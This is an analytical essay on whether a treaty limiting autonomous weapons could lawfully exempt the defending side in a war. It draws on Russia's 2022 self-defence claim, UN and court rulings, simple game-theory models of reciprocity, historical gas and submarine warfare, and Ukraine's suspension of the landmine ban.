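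On the evening of 23 February 2022 in New York, the UN Security Council held an emergency meeting on Ukraine, chaired by Russia, which held the rotating presidency that month. Vladimir Putin announced the invasion on television while the ambassadors were still meeting, according to the United Nations' *Russian Federation Announces 'Special Military Operation' in Ukraine*. Ukraine's ambassador asked his Russian colleague to give up the presidency. The Russian ambassador replied that Kyiv had caused the crisis by attacking the Russian-backed "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk, which had asked Moscow for military help.

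In his address, which The Spectator published in translation as *Full text*, Putin described NATO's expansion as a threat to "the very existence of our state". He recalled that the Soviet Union had put off preparing for the German attack of 1941 and said Russia would not make that mistake twice. In Interfax's report of the speech, *Putin announces special military operation over situation in Donbas*, he said he was acting "in line with Article 51", the part of the UN Charter that preserves the right of self-defence. He also cited treaties with the two republics that the Russian parliament had ratified two days earlier. Russia's ambassador sent the speech to the UN as Russia's formal report of self-defence, in the *Letter dated 24 February 2022 from the Permanent Representative* (2022).

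The speech combined three arguments, and each has a plain answer:

- **Russia was defending itself.** Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and Putin named no attack on Russia that was under way. Some lawyers extend the right to attacks that are about to happen, but he described a danger that might last for decades.
- **Russia was defending the two republics.** A state may help another state that is under attack. But these were parts of Ukraine that Russia had recognised as states only three days earlier. The Russian ambassador cited almost 2,000 ceasefire violations that European monitors had recorded, a total that does not show who fired first.
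- **Russia was stopping a genocide.** Putin offered no evidence of one, and no treaty gives a state the right to invade another to stop a genocide.

Putin also said that Russia did not plan to occupy Ukrainian territory. Seven months later he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions.

Putin's claim of self-defence was false, but it included everything a self-certified exemption would require: a stated threat to survival, a cited legal basis and a notice to the UN. If a rule required only these, Russia could have sent free-hunting drones into Ukraine as a "defender" on the first day.

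### A threat to the state, as judged by the state

Russia's nuclear doctrine shows how far a government can loosen a test of national survival that it applies to itself. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains that the 2020 version reserved the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state". The current version, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It does not define "critical", and it leaves the decision to the president.

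Territorial integrity is an especially easy test to stretch here, because Russia counts the annexed regions as its own. Read literally, the doctrine treats a Ukrainian attempt to free Donetsk as aggression against Russia. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues in *The limits of nuclear threats* (2026) that the annexation looked like an attempt to present the loss of occupied land as an existential threat. The argument persuaded few governments, because most, including Russia's allies, did not recognise the annexation. Russia could also have removed any danger of defeat by withdrawing its troops.

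Senior Russian officials still read the test broadly. According to the state broadcaster Vesti, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, wrote in a law journal in November 2026 that the doctrine in effect allows a preventive nuclear strike when the state's existence is at stake or the country has suffered unacceptable damage. Days later the newspaper Kommersant quoted the foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, as saying that Russia would stop at nothing if a threat became fatal. Putin has been more restrained. In May 2025, after Ukrainian troops had held part of the Kursk region for months, he said he had seen no need for nuclear weapons, according to the Russian site Pronedra.

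Podvig finds some reassurance in this history. Because Russia had published its conditions, other governments could point out that it did not meet them, and in 2022 Russia had to state that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation". A written test for a defender's exemption might restrain false claims in the same way. But China and India joined in pressing Russia because they feared nuclear war, and they would have much less reason to argue with Moscow about whether a drone had selected its own target.

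### More than 400 notifications

Article 51 requires a state that uses force in self-defence to tell the Security Council immediately. The most complete list of these notices is an annex to *Quantum of Silence*, a 2019 Harvard Law School paper by Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum. Their summary for the website Lawfare, *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, puts the total at more than 400 between October 1945 and the end of 2018, or five to six a year.

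The total includes reports from genuine victims, so it does not measure false claims, and the researchers describe the entries only as "apparent" reports of "purported" self-defence. It does not measure the number of wars either, because a state can report more than once. Turkey alone sent four letters in 2018 and 2019 about its operations in Syria and Iraq, according to *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council* (Sievers and Daws, 2019). Other uses of force are never reported. Only eleven of the 75 partners in the American-led coalition against the Islamic State group had sent letters about it.

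The list does show that claiming self-defence is routine and requires only a letter. Opponents can also claim it against each other. In 2018 Turkey cited Article 51 for its operations inside Syria, which Syria called aggression. The same year, Syria cited the article for firing on Israeli aircraft that had bombed Syrian sites.

Nobody at the UN sorts true claims of self-defence from false ones. The Security Council has no procedure for reviewing the letters in which states make these claims, and Mexico's delegate wondered whether it was more than "a filing office" for them. Sievers and Daws expect states to go on deciding for themselves what counts as self-defence.

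A treaty could not settle which side is defending by accepting every claim of self-defence that no other state objects to. Lewis and colleagues point out that most claims about the right to use force draw no public reply. They warn against treating silence as agreement, partly because the UN does not routinely tell other states that it has received a letter making such a claim.

### Who could rule

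The Security Council has the strongest powers, because it can determine that a state has committed aggression and bind every UN member to act on that finding. It can also act quickly. In August 1990 it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened and affirmed Kuwait's right of self-defence four days later.

Each of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, however, and on 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania (2022) protested that Article 27(3) of the Charter obliged Russia to abstain. That article requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in decisions about peaceful settlement, and Council members have long neglected it. Three years later the Council adopted Resolution 2774 on the war by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The United Nations (2025) reported that an amendment that would have mentioned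 Russia's "full-scale invasion" did not get enough votes.

The General Assembly, where all members have a vote and none has a veto, reached a decision within a week of the invasion. On 2 March 2022 it passed the resolution *Aggression against Ukraine* by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. According to the Associated Press' *UN Assembly votes to demand that Russia stop war in Ukraine*, the resolution deplored Russia's "aggression" and demanded a complete withdrawal. The resolution needed two-thirds of the states voting for or against, and got almost 97 percent.

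But the General Assembly can only recommend, and Russia did not withdraw. Support for later resolutions fell. In February 2025 a Ukrainian and European resolution passed by 93 to 18 with 65 abstentions, and the United Nations noted that the United States had voted against it alongside Russia. A year later, a resolution calling for a ceasefire passed by 107 to 12 with 51 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Marks 'Grim' Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine* (2026).

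These texts contained different requests, so the vote counts do not show that governments changed their minds about who invaded. Both would also have met the two-thirds threshold. Still, an exemption that the Assembly had to renew each year would depend partly on who was in power in Washington.

The International Court of Justice can judge a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority. Russia had accused Ukraine of genocide, so Ukraine brought its case indirectly, under the Genocide Convention, which both states have joined and which lets the Court settle disputes about it. On 16 March 2022 the Court ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its military operations, and doubted that the Convention allowed a state to use force abroad to prevent genocide. Russia ignored the order. In February 2024 the Court decided that it could not rule under the Convention on whether the invasion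 was lawful. It agreed to consider only Ukraine's request for a finding that Ukraine had not committed genocide in the east.

When the Court does have authority, it can reject a false plea of self-defence, but this can take years. In 1986, two years after Nicaragua sued, it rejected the American plea over attacks on Nicaragua. In 2005, it rejected Uganda's plea over its invasion of Congo, more than six years after Congo sued and two years after Uganda had withdrawn its troops.

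The International Criminal Court tries individuals, and since 2018 it has been able to try leaders for aggression. Russia has not joined the Court, so the Court cannot try its leaders on that charge unless the Security Council refers the case. The Court's warrant for Putin's arrest over the deportation of children does not depend on who started the war.

In June 2025, Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, agreed to set up a special tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine. It can prosecute the leaders most responsible, but a president, prime minister or foreign minister cannot stand trial while in office. Its founders had to decide which side was the aggressor before they could create it. Such a tribunal might punish a false claim of self-defence years later, but it cannot decide in the first month of a war which army may relax its limits on autonomous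 weapons.

### Wars in which both sides say they are defending

An honest judge could easily identify Ukraine as the defender in 2022. Other wars are harder to judge, sometimes because the facts are disputed and sometimes because the two sides are answering different questions.

Ukraine's entry into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 is one of the simpler cases. Russia called it a provocation and an attack on its civilians. Ukraine said it was protecting its neighbouring Sumy region and making Russia divert troops, as part of the same defence that had begun in 2022. Self-defence can include necessary and proportionate force on the attacker's territory, so Ukraine did not become the aggressor by crossing the border. The location of the troops alone therefore does not show which side is defending. A state could stop counting as the defender if it tried to keep the land it had taken.

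In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. It said Iran was close to building a nuclear weapon and meant to destroy Israel. Iran called the attack aggression and said it was acting in self-defence when it fired missiles back. The United States then bombed three nuclear sites and told the Security Council that it was helping Israel defend itself.

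Under a definition that the General Assembly adopted in 1974, the state that uses force first, in breach of the Charter, is presumed to be the aggressor. That favours Iran in its June 2025 war with Israel, since a weapons programme is not an armed attack. Israel's supporters reply that no state has to wait for a nuclear bomb to fall, and that Iran had already fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and had long armed groups that attacked it. Who used force first depends largely on whether the June 2025 war was a new one or part of an older one.

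The Council did assign blame in the larger war of 2026, when the United States and Israel were again fighting Iran. The Better World Campaign's *UN, Explained* reports that Resolution 2817, adopted in March, condemned Iran's missile and drone strikes on six Gulf states and Jordan and reaffirmed those states' right to defend themselves. Iran said that it was responding to an attack and aiming at bases its attackers used. The Council may have been right about the Gulf states, but the United States could have vetoed any text that condemned its own strikes, so the Council could condemn only Iran's.

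In Gaza the two sides disagree about when the relevant war began. Israel says it has been defending itself since 7 October 2023, when Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Many Palestinians and their supporters say Israel is the occupying power and they are resisting the occupation. They cite the International Court of Justice, which advised in 2004 that Article 51 did not cover threats arising inside territory Israel controlled, and in 2024 that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful. Israel answers that it withdrew from Gaza in 2005, and that many governments have accepted self-defence against armed groups since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Neither a right to resist occupation nor a right of self-defence permits killing civilians.

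The General Assembly did not settle the matter either. In October 2023 Canada proposed adding a condemnation of the Hamas attack to a resolution calling for a truce. The amendment received 88 votes to 55, short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

### McMahan and his critics on Israel

Philosophers who work with clear principles and no veto also disagree about Gaza. McMahan judges that both sides had a just cause, because the Palestinians had a claim to be free of occupation and Israel had a claim to be safe from massacre. He nevertheless concludes that the war was unjust on both sides. In his view, Hamas's violence was not necessary to win Palestinian freedom, and Israel's invasion was neither necessary nor proportionate, because Israel could have strengthened its border, improved its missile defences and worked in good faith towards a Palestinian state.

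McMahan's critics reject nearly every step of his argument. They argue that Hamas has sought to destroy Israel since its founding charter, so it had no just cause. Israel had already built an expensive barrier around Gaza, which failed on 7 October. They also accuse McMahan of being more lenient towards Ukraine. He calls Ukraine's war a paradigm of just defence and leaves Russian soldiers' deaths out of the proportionality calculation, although he has written elsewhere that the deaths of unjust soldiers can make a war disproportionate. They say that if it is proportionate to fight for years to save a country's independence, it must be proportionate to fight an enemy that intends to murder its people.

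The comparison with Ukraine is weaker than it looks, because a war can be proportionate to the threat it answers and still kill too many bystanders. McMahan's critics have a stronger case on necessity, which depends heavily on guesses about what Hamas would have done next.

Much of the disagreement about which side is defending would remain even if everyone accepted the same account of 7 October. A judge could avoid it by asking only who launched the latest armed attack. That test would give a quick answer for Israel in October 2023, but it would also allow a state to provoke an attack and then claim the exemption.

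In some wars, neither side is a defender who could be exempted. McMahan holds that the war between Russia and Ukraine as a whole is neither just nor unjust, and he judges Russia's war against Ukraine separately from Ukraine's war against Russia. Both sides' wars can then be unjust, as he thinks they were in Gaza, and a judge would have to be allowed to rule that neither side's war is just.

### The argument from misuse

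McMahan would keep the law equal for much the same reason as Rodin. He argues that people who fight for unjust causes mostly believe, or at least say, that their causes are just, so both sides would use any extra permissions. Russia's invasion is an example. A soldier who believed Putin's speech would have thought he was on the defending side, and one who did not would still have had orders from a government that claimed to be.

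The argument concerns what the law can achieve, so it would weaken if the world had a better way of deciding which side is defending. McMahan has suggested creating an impartial court to judge whether wars are just, and thinks the law might then treat the two sides differently.

A Ukrainian official could object that false claims of self-defence are no reason to deny true ones, since countries keep the plea even though murderers use it too. Like a government, a citizen has to judge the danger herself before any court can rule on it. But she knows that a jury will probably examine her decision afterwards and that a false plea can send her to prison. A head of government who falsely claims self-defence has little to fear from a court while he remains in power, and his army's mistakes may kill many people before he loses power.

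### How good would the judge have to be?

A simple model, with invented values, shows when a ruling would be worth having. The outcome when both armies keep equal limits is set at zero. B is the benefit when the true defender relaxes its limits, and H is the harm when the aggressor does. H includes the deaths of the defender's soldiers and civilians from the aggressor's weapons.

If each side certifies itself as the defender, both relax the limits, and the net effect is B − H. If B is larger than H, the world is better off when both sides relax the limits, which is an argument against having them at all. The exemption matters when H is larger, as it may well be if the aggressor has more drones or cares less whom they hit.

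Now suppose that a judge exempts exactly one side and the other side obeys. If the judge picks the true defender with probability q, the expected result is

qB − (1 − q)H.

This is better than equal limits only if it is greater than zero, which means that

q > H / (B + H).

With B = 1 and H = 2, the judge must be right more than two-thirds of the time. If H were nine times B, the judge would have to be right more than 90% of the time.

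| Arrangement, with B = 1 and H = 2 | Result |
|---|---|
| Both sides keep equal limits | 0 |
| Each side certifies itself | −1 |
| Judge right half the time, refused side obeys | −0.5 |
| Judge right two-thirds of the time, refused side obeys | 0 |
| Judge right nine times in ten, refused side obeys | +0.7 |
| Any judge, refused side relaxes anyway | −1 |

The last row gives the same result as self-certification, because both sides end up using the weapons whatever the judge rules. If the judge is always right but aggressors who are refused the exemption disobey in a fraction d of wars, the result is B − dH, or 1 − 2d in the example. The exemption is then worse than equal limits once they disobey more than half the time. For a judge who is right nine times in ten, the break-even rate of disobedience is about 41 percent.

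The model leaves out delays in ruling and wars that nobody rules on. A ruling in the second year of a war doesn't help the defender in the first, when it may need help most. If a defender had to wait for the Security Council's approval, Kuwait would have qualified within days, but Ukraine would never have qualified. States attacked by a permanent member, or by a country under its protection, would have no exemption, and these states often face the strongest enemies.

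Among existing bodies, the General Assembly comes closest to meeting the model's requirements. It reached a verdict on Ukraine in six days, no state could veto that verdict, and it was right. The Assembly would probably do worse on Gaza or Iran, where alliances and history divide the votes. Requiring a very large majority, perhaps nine-tenths of the votes cast, could limit an exemption to clear cases. Ukraine would have qualified in March 2022, but by February 2025 the share of votes in its favor had fallen to 84 percent.

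In Ukraine's case, though, the main obstacle was compliance rather than accuracy. Russia ignored the Assembly's demand to withdraw and the International Court's order to suspend operations, and it would hardly have obeyed limits on its drones from which the same bodies had exempted Ukraine. It might not have obeyed equal limits either. If so, the zero in the first row is too optimistic, and Ukraine's best argument for relaxing its own limits would be Russia's breaches rather than its invasion.

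## Would others keep the limits if defenders could drop them?

An outside ruling would probably not have made Russia keep limits on autonomous weapons, but fear of Ukraine's response might have. An army sometimes holds back a weapon because it expects the other side to use it in return, a motive that lawyers and political scientists call reciprocity. Exempting the defender weakens this motive, because the defender may already be using the weapon.

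### Restraint as a repeated game

A game with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two armies fight for many rounds, each perhaps a month long. In every round, each army either keeps the autonomy limits or relaxes them, and the numbers measure how well one army does.

| | Enemy keeps the limits | Enemy relaxes them |
|---|---|---|
| Army keeps the limits | 3 | 0 |
| Army relaxes them | 5 | 1 |

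In a single round, an army does better by relaxing the limits, whatever the enemy does. But if both armies relax them, each scores 1, whereas each would score 3 if both kept them.

Repetition can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each army keeps the limits until the other relaxes them, and relaxes them in every round after that. An army that breaks first gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, while two armies that never break get 3 each time. Let w be the weight an army gives to the next round compared with the present one. Restraint pays if

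3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w),

which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2. So equal restraint can last when each side gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. It may still fail, because two armies that each expect the other to relax will both do so.

A state that expects to be destroyed gives the next round less weight. If its government sees a 60 percent chance that it will be gone by then, that weight, w, can be at most 0.4. Restraint is worth 5 and relaxing about 5.7. The temptation to relax the limits is therefore strongest for a state that fears for its survival, but a failing aggressor would feel it too.

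Under a defender's exemption, the defender relaxes the limits from the start. The aggressor then gets 0 by obeying them and 1 by relaxing them, in every round, however much it cares about the future. The defender cannot threaten to relax in response, because it has already done so. Only an outside penalty worth more than 1 a round, such as lost trade or another country's entry into the war, would hold the aggressor to the limits. If the penalty is smaller, the defender gets 1 a round instead of the 3 it would have got under equal restraint.

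If the aggressor has already relaxed the limits, though, the defender gets 0 by keeping them and 1 by relaxing them, so it does better to relax. But a rule that let either side respond to the other's breach would also let the defender relax them in that case, and would still deter an aggressor that had not yet broken the limits.

The game assumes that each army can see what the other is doing, and it counts civilian deaths only as far as governments care about them. It leaves out other reasons armies obey rules, such as conviction, discipline and concern for their allies' opinion.

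### Morrow's data

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) that international law works only as far as the parties can enforce it on themselves. He tested this on a dataset he built with Hyeran Jo. According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, New Rambler Review's review of his later book, the data cover all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991, divided into pairs of enemies. Morrow rated how well each side in a pair complied with the law towards the other on nine issues, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians.

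In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) reports that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty they had ratified, but ratification made no difference to other governments' behaviour. Reciprocity was stronger when both enemies had ratified. According to the New Rambler Review, joint ratification made restraint more likely, but also made violations on both sides more likely once restraint had failed. That is roughly what the game predicts if each side learns from a treaty what the other will punish. Morrow and Jo's *Replication data for: Compliance with the Laws of War* gives a similar explanation, that treaties strengthen reciprocity by clarifying which acts are violations.

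Valentino, Huth and Croco found that signing the Hague or Geneva Conventions did not reduce the intentional killing of civilians. This is compatible with Morrow's result, because he studied nine issues rather than one and his main finding concerns treaties that both enemies had ratified. Morrow and Jo also found that compliance varied with how much scope individuals had to break the rules. For example, a general can control the use of stored gas shells more easily than he can supervise every soldier who enters a village.

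The results suggest that Russia's signature on limits for autonomous weapons would do little by itself to restrain it, since Russia is not a democracy. Its fear of a Ukrainian response would matter more, and an exemption for defenders would remove much of that fear. Individuals would also have room to break the limits, because front-line units in Ukraine often buy and modify their own drones.

These data do not directly test a defender's exemption, since the treaties did not set looser rules for the side that was attacked. States that ratify a treaty may also be the ones that already meant to obey it. The nearest comparison is wars in which only one side had ratified, and reciprocity was weaker in those.

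### Gas and submarines in the First World War

In the Hague Declaration of 1899, Germany, France and other states agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases, but the promise applied only in wars between parties to the declaration. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) treats such conditions as a basic feature of the law of war, under which states historically owed many duties only to enemies who had accepted the same ones.

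French troops carried tear-gas cartridges in 1914, and German artillery fired irritant shells that autumn. On 17 April 1915 Germany accused the British in a communiqué of using asphyxiating gas near Ypres in Belgium. Five days later German troops released more than 150 tons of chlorine there from nearly 6,000 cylinders. Germany argued that its enemies had used gas first and that cylinders were not projectiles. Britain called the attack a barbarity, then used chlorine itself at Loos in September. Both sides later used phosgene and mustard gas. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers by the usual estimates, roughly one in a hundred of the war's military dead.

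In the First World War, Germany, which had invaded Belgium and France, was the first to use lethal gas on a large scale, and it claimed to be responding to the defenders' use of gas. Britain and France then justified using it too by pointing to Germany's attacks. Germany also said it was fighting a defensive war, so an exemption for defenders would have given it another argument for using gas.

The submarine war followed a similar course. Under the older rules, a warship had to stop a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this could be rammed or shelled. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone where its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning, and called this a response to the British blockade. In March Britain extended the blockade to all German trade, citing the submarine campaign as its reason.

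Germany held back for a time, mainly because it feared American entry into the war. After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing almost 1,200 people, the United States protested, and Germany restricted its submarine attacks over the following year. By January 1917, German admirals were promising to starve Britain into peace within about five months, before American troops could affect the outcome. Germany resumed unrestricted attacks on 1 February, and the United States declared war in April. The threat of American entry had restrained Germany only while its leaders expected the war to last long enough for American troops to matter.

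### What happened to those limits afterwards

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, and many states reserved the right to use it if an enemy did so first. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, against enemies that could not reply in kind. This pattern fits well with the idea that states hold back when they expect the enemy to retaliate.

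In June 1940 General John Dill, the head of the British army, proposed spraying German landing forces with mustard gas, and Churchill supported preparations. One of Dill's staff objected that Britain would lose the moral advantage of keeping its promise not to use gas first, and that retaliation would be terrible on a crowded island. The invasion never came, so nobody knows whether Britain would have gone ahead, but a defender with an excellent cause was ready to do so. Desperation does not always lead a state to use such weapons, though. Germany had nerve agents and did not use them even in 1945, when its government faced certain destruction.

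The submarine rules held up less well. Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan had all accepted them again by the late 1930s. The United States was plainly the defender when its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. At Nuremberg, the judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the Americans had fought in the same way in the Pacific. The defender's decision to drop the limit therefore made it harder to punish an aggressor's admiral for breaking it.

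Military value probably had a lot to do with the different fates of gas and submarines. Soldiers could wear masks against gas, and the wind sometimes blew it back on the army that released it. Submarines nearly cut off Britain's food in 1917. In the game, increasing the payoff for relaxing alone from 5 to 9 raises the weight required for restraint from one half to three quarters.

### The landmine treaty as the closest test

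A landmine attacks without anyone choosing its victim, so Lundgren and Wood are right that many definitions of an autonomous weapon include it. It is also the weapon for which an invaded state has most openly sought an exemption.

Members of the 1997 Ottawa Convention undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and the treaty allows no reservations. Russia, China and the United States never joined. A member may leave on six months' notice, but under Article 20(3), one that is at war when the notice period ends remains bound until the war is over.

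Ukraine joined the Ottawa Convention in 2006 with more than six million mines. According to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), by two lawyers from Ukraine's defence ministry, Ukraine cut its stock from 5.6 million to 3.4 million between 2015 and 2020. Russian-backed forces were laying mines in eastern Ukraine at the time. In the game's terms, Ukraine was accepting the payoff of 0, at least officially. However, Human Rights Watch (2025) notes that Ukraine is investigating reports that its own troops fired mines around Izium in 2022, and a notice carried by ReliefWeb (2025) describes Ukrainian mine use as a grave breach.

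In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the Ottawa Convention. Its foreign ministry, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), said that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" and that the treaty restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence. In parliament, 299 of the 334 members present voted for the suspension. In an explanatory note, the government promised to return to the treaty once the threat to Ukraine's independence had passed.

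This is very close to a claim for a defender's exemption, and it ran into legal trouble at once. Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. It cited the following changes:

- Russia had broken the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which it promised not to use force against Ukraine.
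- Russian leaders had allegedly declared that they meant to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation.

Human Rights Watch replied that states wrote the treaty for war, and that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention excludes the outbreak of hostilities from the rule on changed circumstances. Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that the invasion could arguably count as a fundamental change, but that no international tribunal has accepted such a plea since the Vienna Convention came into force. Even if one did, Ukraine would have to follow a procedure with the other members, so it could not suspend the treaty immediately on its own.

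Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the members that formally objected to Ukraine's suspension, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine’s suspension not allowed under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*. At their annual meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, the members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The Ukrainian lawyers had already pointed out that this meeting has no power to judge violations. No court has ruled on whether the suspension is lawful.

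### Five neighbours and one front in Korea

By April 2025, before Ukraine acted, the Baltic states, Poland and Finland had all signalled that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their exits in December 2025. Finland followed in January 2026, and Poland's exit took effect on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five border Russia, but their exits were lawful because none was at war. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

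Lithuania had also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first member to do so. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the treaty had 112 full members, with no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any of them since its adoption in 2008. Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have both used cluster munitions in the war, and the United States and Turkey have disclosed plans to send more to Ukraine.

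The United States asked for an exemption from the mine treaty while states were still writing it. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) explained that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Koreans, 27 miles from Seoul. The mines lay in a marked strip where no civilians lived. Supporters of the ban feared that an exception would lead other states to ask for their own, as Leklem reported in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*. The drafters refused the request. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* thought the drafters were also reluctant to permit expensive, self-destructing American mines while banning the cheap ones that poor countries could make.

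The United States then adopted the exception as its own policy, announcing in a White House *FACT SHEET* (2014) that it would follow the treaty's key requirements everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. The Trump administration cancelled that limit in 2020, saying that it could put American troops at a severe disadvantage. President Biden restored it in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024. In December 2025 a memorandum from the Department of War (2025) removed all geographic limits again, though the mines must still self-destruct within 30 days. The memorandum justifies this on the grounds that mines help outnumbered forces defend themselves, the same argument Clinton had made for Korea alone.

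By late 2026 the mine treaty had 162 members, four fewer than before the exits. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The five exits can account for little of that total, because none took effect before December 2025. In the ICRC's *Any use of anti-personnel mines, by anyone, anywhere and under any circumstances* (2026), its vice-president asked governments to condemn all use, which makes no exception for defenders.

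Neighbours that feared being attacked next also relaxed the limits, but members far from Russia had not. Ukraine's suspension cannot have caused its neighbours' exits, which had already been announced, and Ukraine's own lawyers call those exits "arguably the last straw" for Kyiv. Russia's invasion was a cause of both the exits and the suspension. The record therefore gives some support to the worry about spread, though the neighbours seem to have responded to the threat from Russia before Ukraine set a precedent.

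### Leaving before a war or during one

Treaties differ in whether a member may leave when it needs to most.

| Treaty | Notice | Exit during a war |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa Convention on mines | Six months | Takes effect only after the war |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Six months | Takes effect only after the war |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | One year | Takes effect only after the war |
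| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Allowed if the member's supreme interests are in danger |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | Allowed if the member's supreme interests are in danger |

Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council. North Korea, the only state to have announced its withdrawal, did so in 2003, citing American threats, and tested a bomb in 2006. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons would give an invaded state a lawful way out, but an attacker could use it too, because each government judges its own danger. Russia, for example, could have used Putin's speech of February 2022 as its explanation.

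The bar on leaving in wartime avoids that problem but favours the aggressor, which chooses when the war starts. It can give notice seven months before invading and no longer be bound when it attacks, while its victim still is. A state that expects to be attacked and wants to leave therefore has to do so in peacetime, as five of Russia's neighbours did. Kolb worries that the strict rule may also discourage states from joining.

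An exemption that began when a member was attacked might have kept some of the five in the treaty, but probably not all, because they want mines in their depots before any invasion. To satisfy them, the exemption would have had to allow production and storage in peacetime, which would have left little of the ban.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could use a narrower solution that already exists in Article 7 of the CCW. Under that article, a party is bound by a protocol towards other parties to that protocol, and towards a state outside it only if that state accepts and applies the rules. If the Geneva talks produced a protocol that Ukraine joined and Russia refused, it would not bind Ukraine in its war with Russia, unless the drafters changed this rule. The general law of war would still apply. Nobody would have to decide who the aggressor was, and Russia could make the protocol's limits binding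 on Ukraine by joining. The Ottawa Convention has no such condition, so it bound Ukraine even though Russia had not joined.

### Where autonomous weapons differ

A state that has destroyed its mines needs factories and months to replace them. But a drone can carry software both for piloted flight and for hunting targets on its own, and a soldier may need only to change a setting. A government could therefore relax its limits overnight and restore them as quickly. Its enemy would have good reason to suspect that it had already relaxed them, and so less reason to keep its own limits in return.

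Mines also mostly help an army to hold ground, so a Finnish minefield on the border doesn't threaten Russia with invasion. Free-hunting drones can also support an attack, so a state that adopts them gives its neighbours more reason to follow, even if it says they are for defence. However, drones don't lie in fields for decades as mines do, so the harm from relaxing the limits could end sooner.

The mine ban had a quarter of a century to take hold before any member left. Global Rift reports that members have destroyed more than 55 million mines and that even many states outside the treaty largely avoided using them. Limits on autonomous weapons have no such history, and Russia has already sent drones to choose their own targets in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty that exempted defenders from the start would have to establish restraint while the two armies with the most experience of these weapons both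 claimed to be exempt.

Whether states keep the limits may depend more on how useful the weapons prove to be than on any treaty clause. Most of the measured gain in Ukraine's ground attacks comes from drones that home in on a target a pilot has chosen. If that remains true, requiring human approval would hamper a defender's ground attacks fairly little, and restraint could survive as it did with gas. Interceptors that must stop hundreds of drones in a few minutes are more like submarines, where restraint failed, and a rule requiring human approval for each one would probably not last through a serious war.

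## Could an exemption be checked, and ended after the war?

A defender's exemption would permit some autonomous attacks and forbid others, so somebody would have to tell them apart and make sure that the permission ended after the war.

### What inspectors can count

Members of the Ottawa Convention report how many mines they hold and destroy, and a visitor to a depot can count the mines there. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, experts built a detector that told missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives this example and argues that AI systems have nothing comparable to measure.

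An armed drone looks the same whether or not a person approves its attacks. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that checking in advance fails because armies would find inspections of the control software far too intrusive, and soldiers could load a different version once the inspectors had left.

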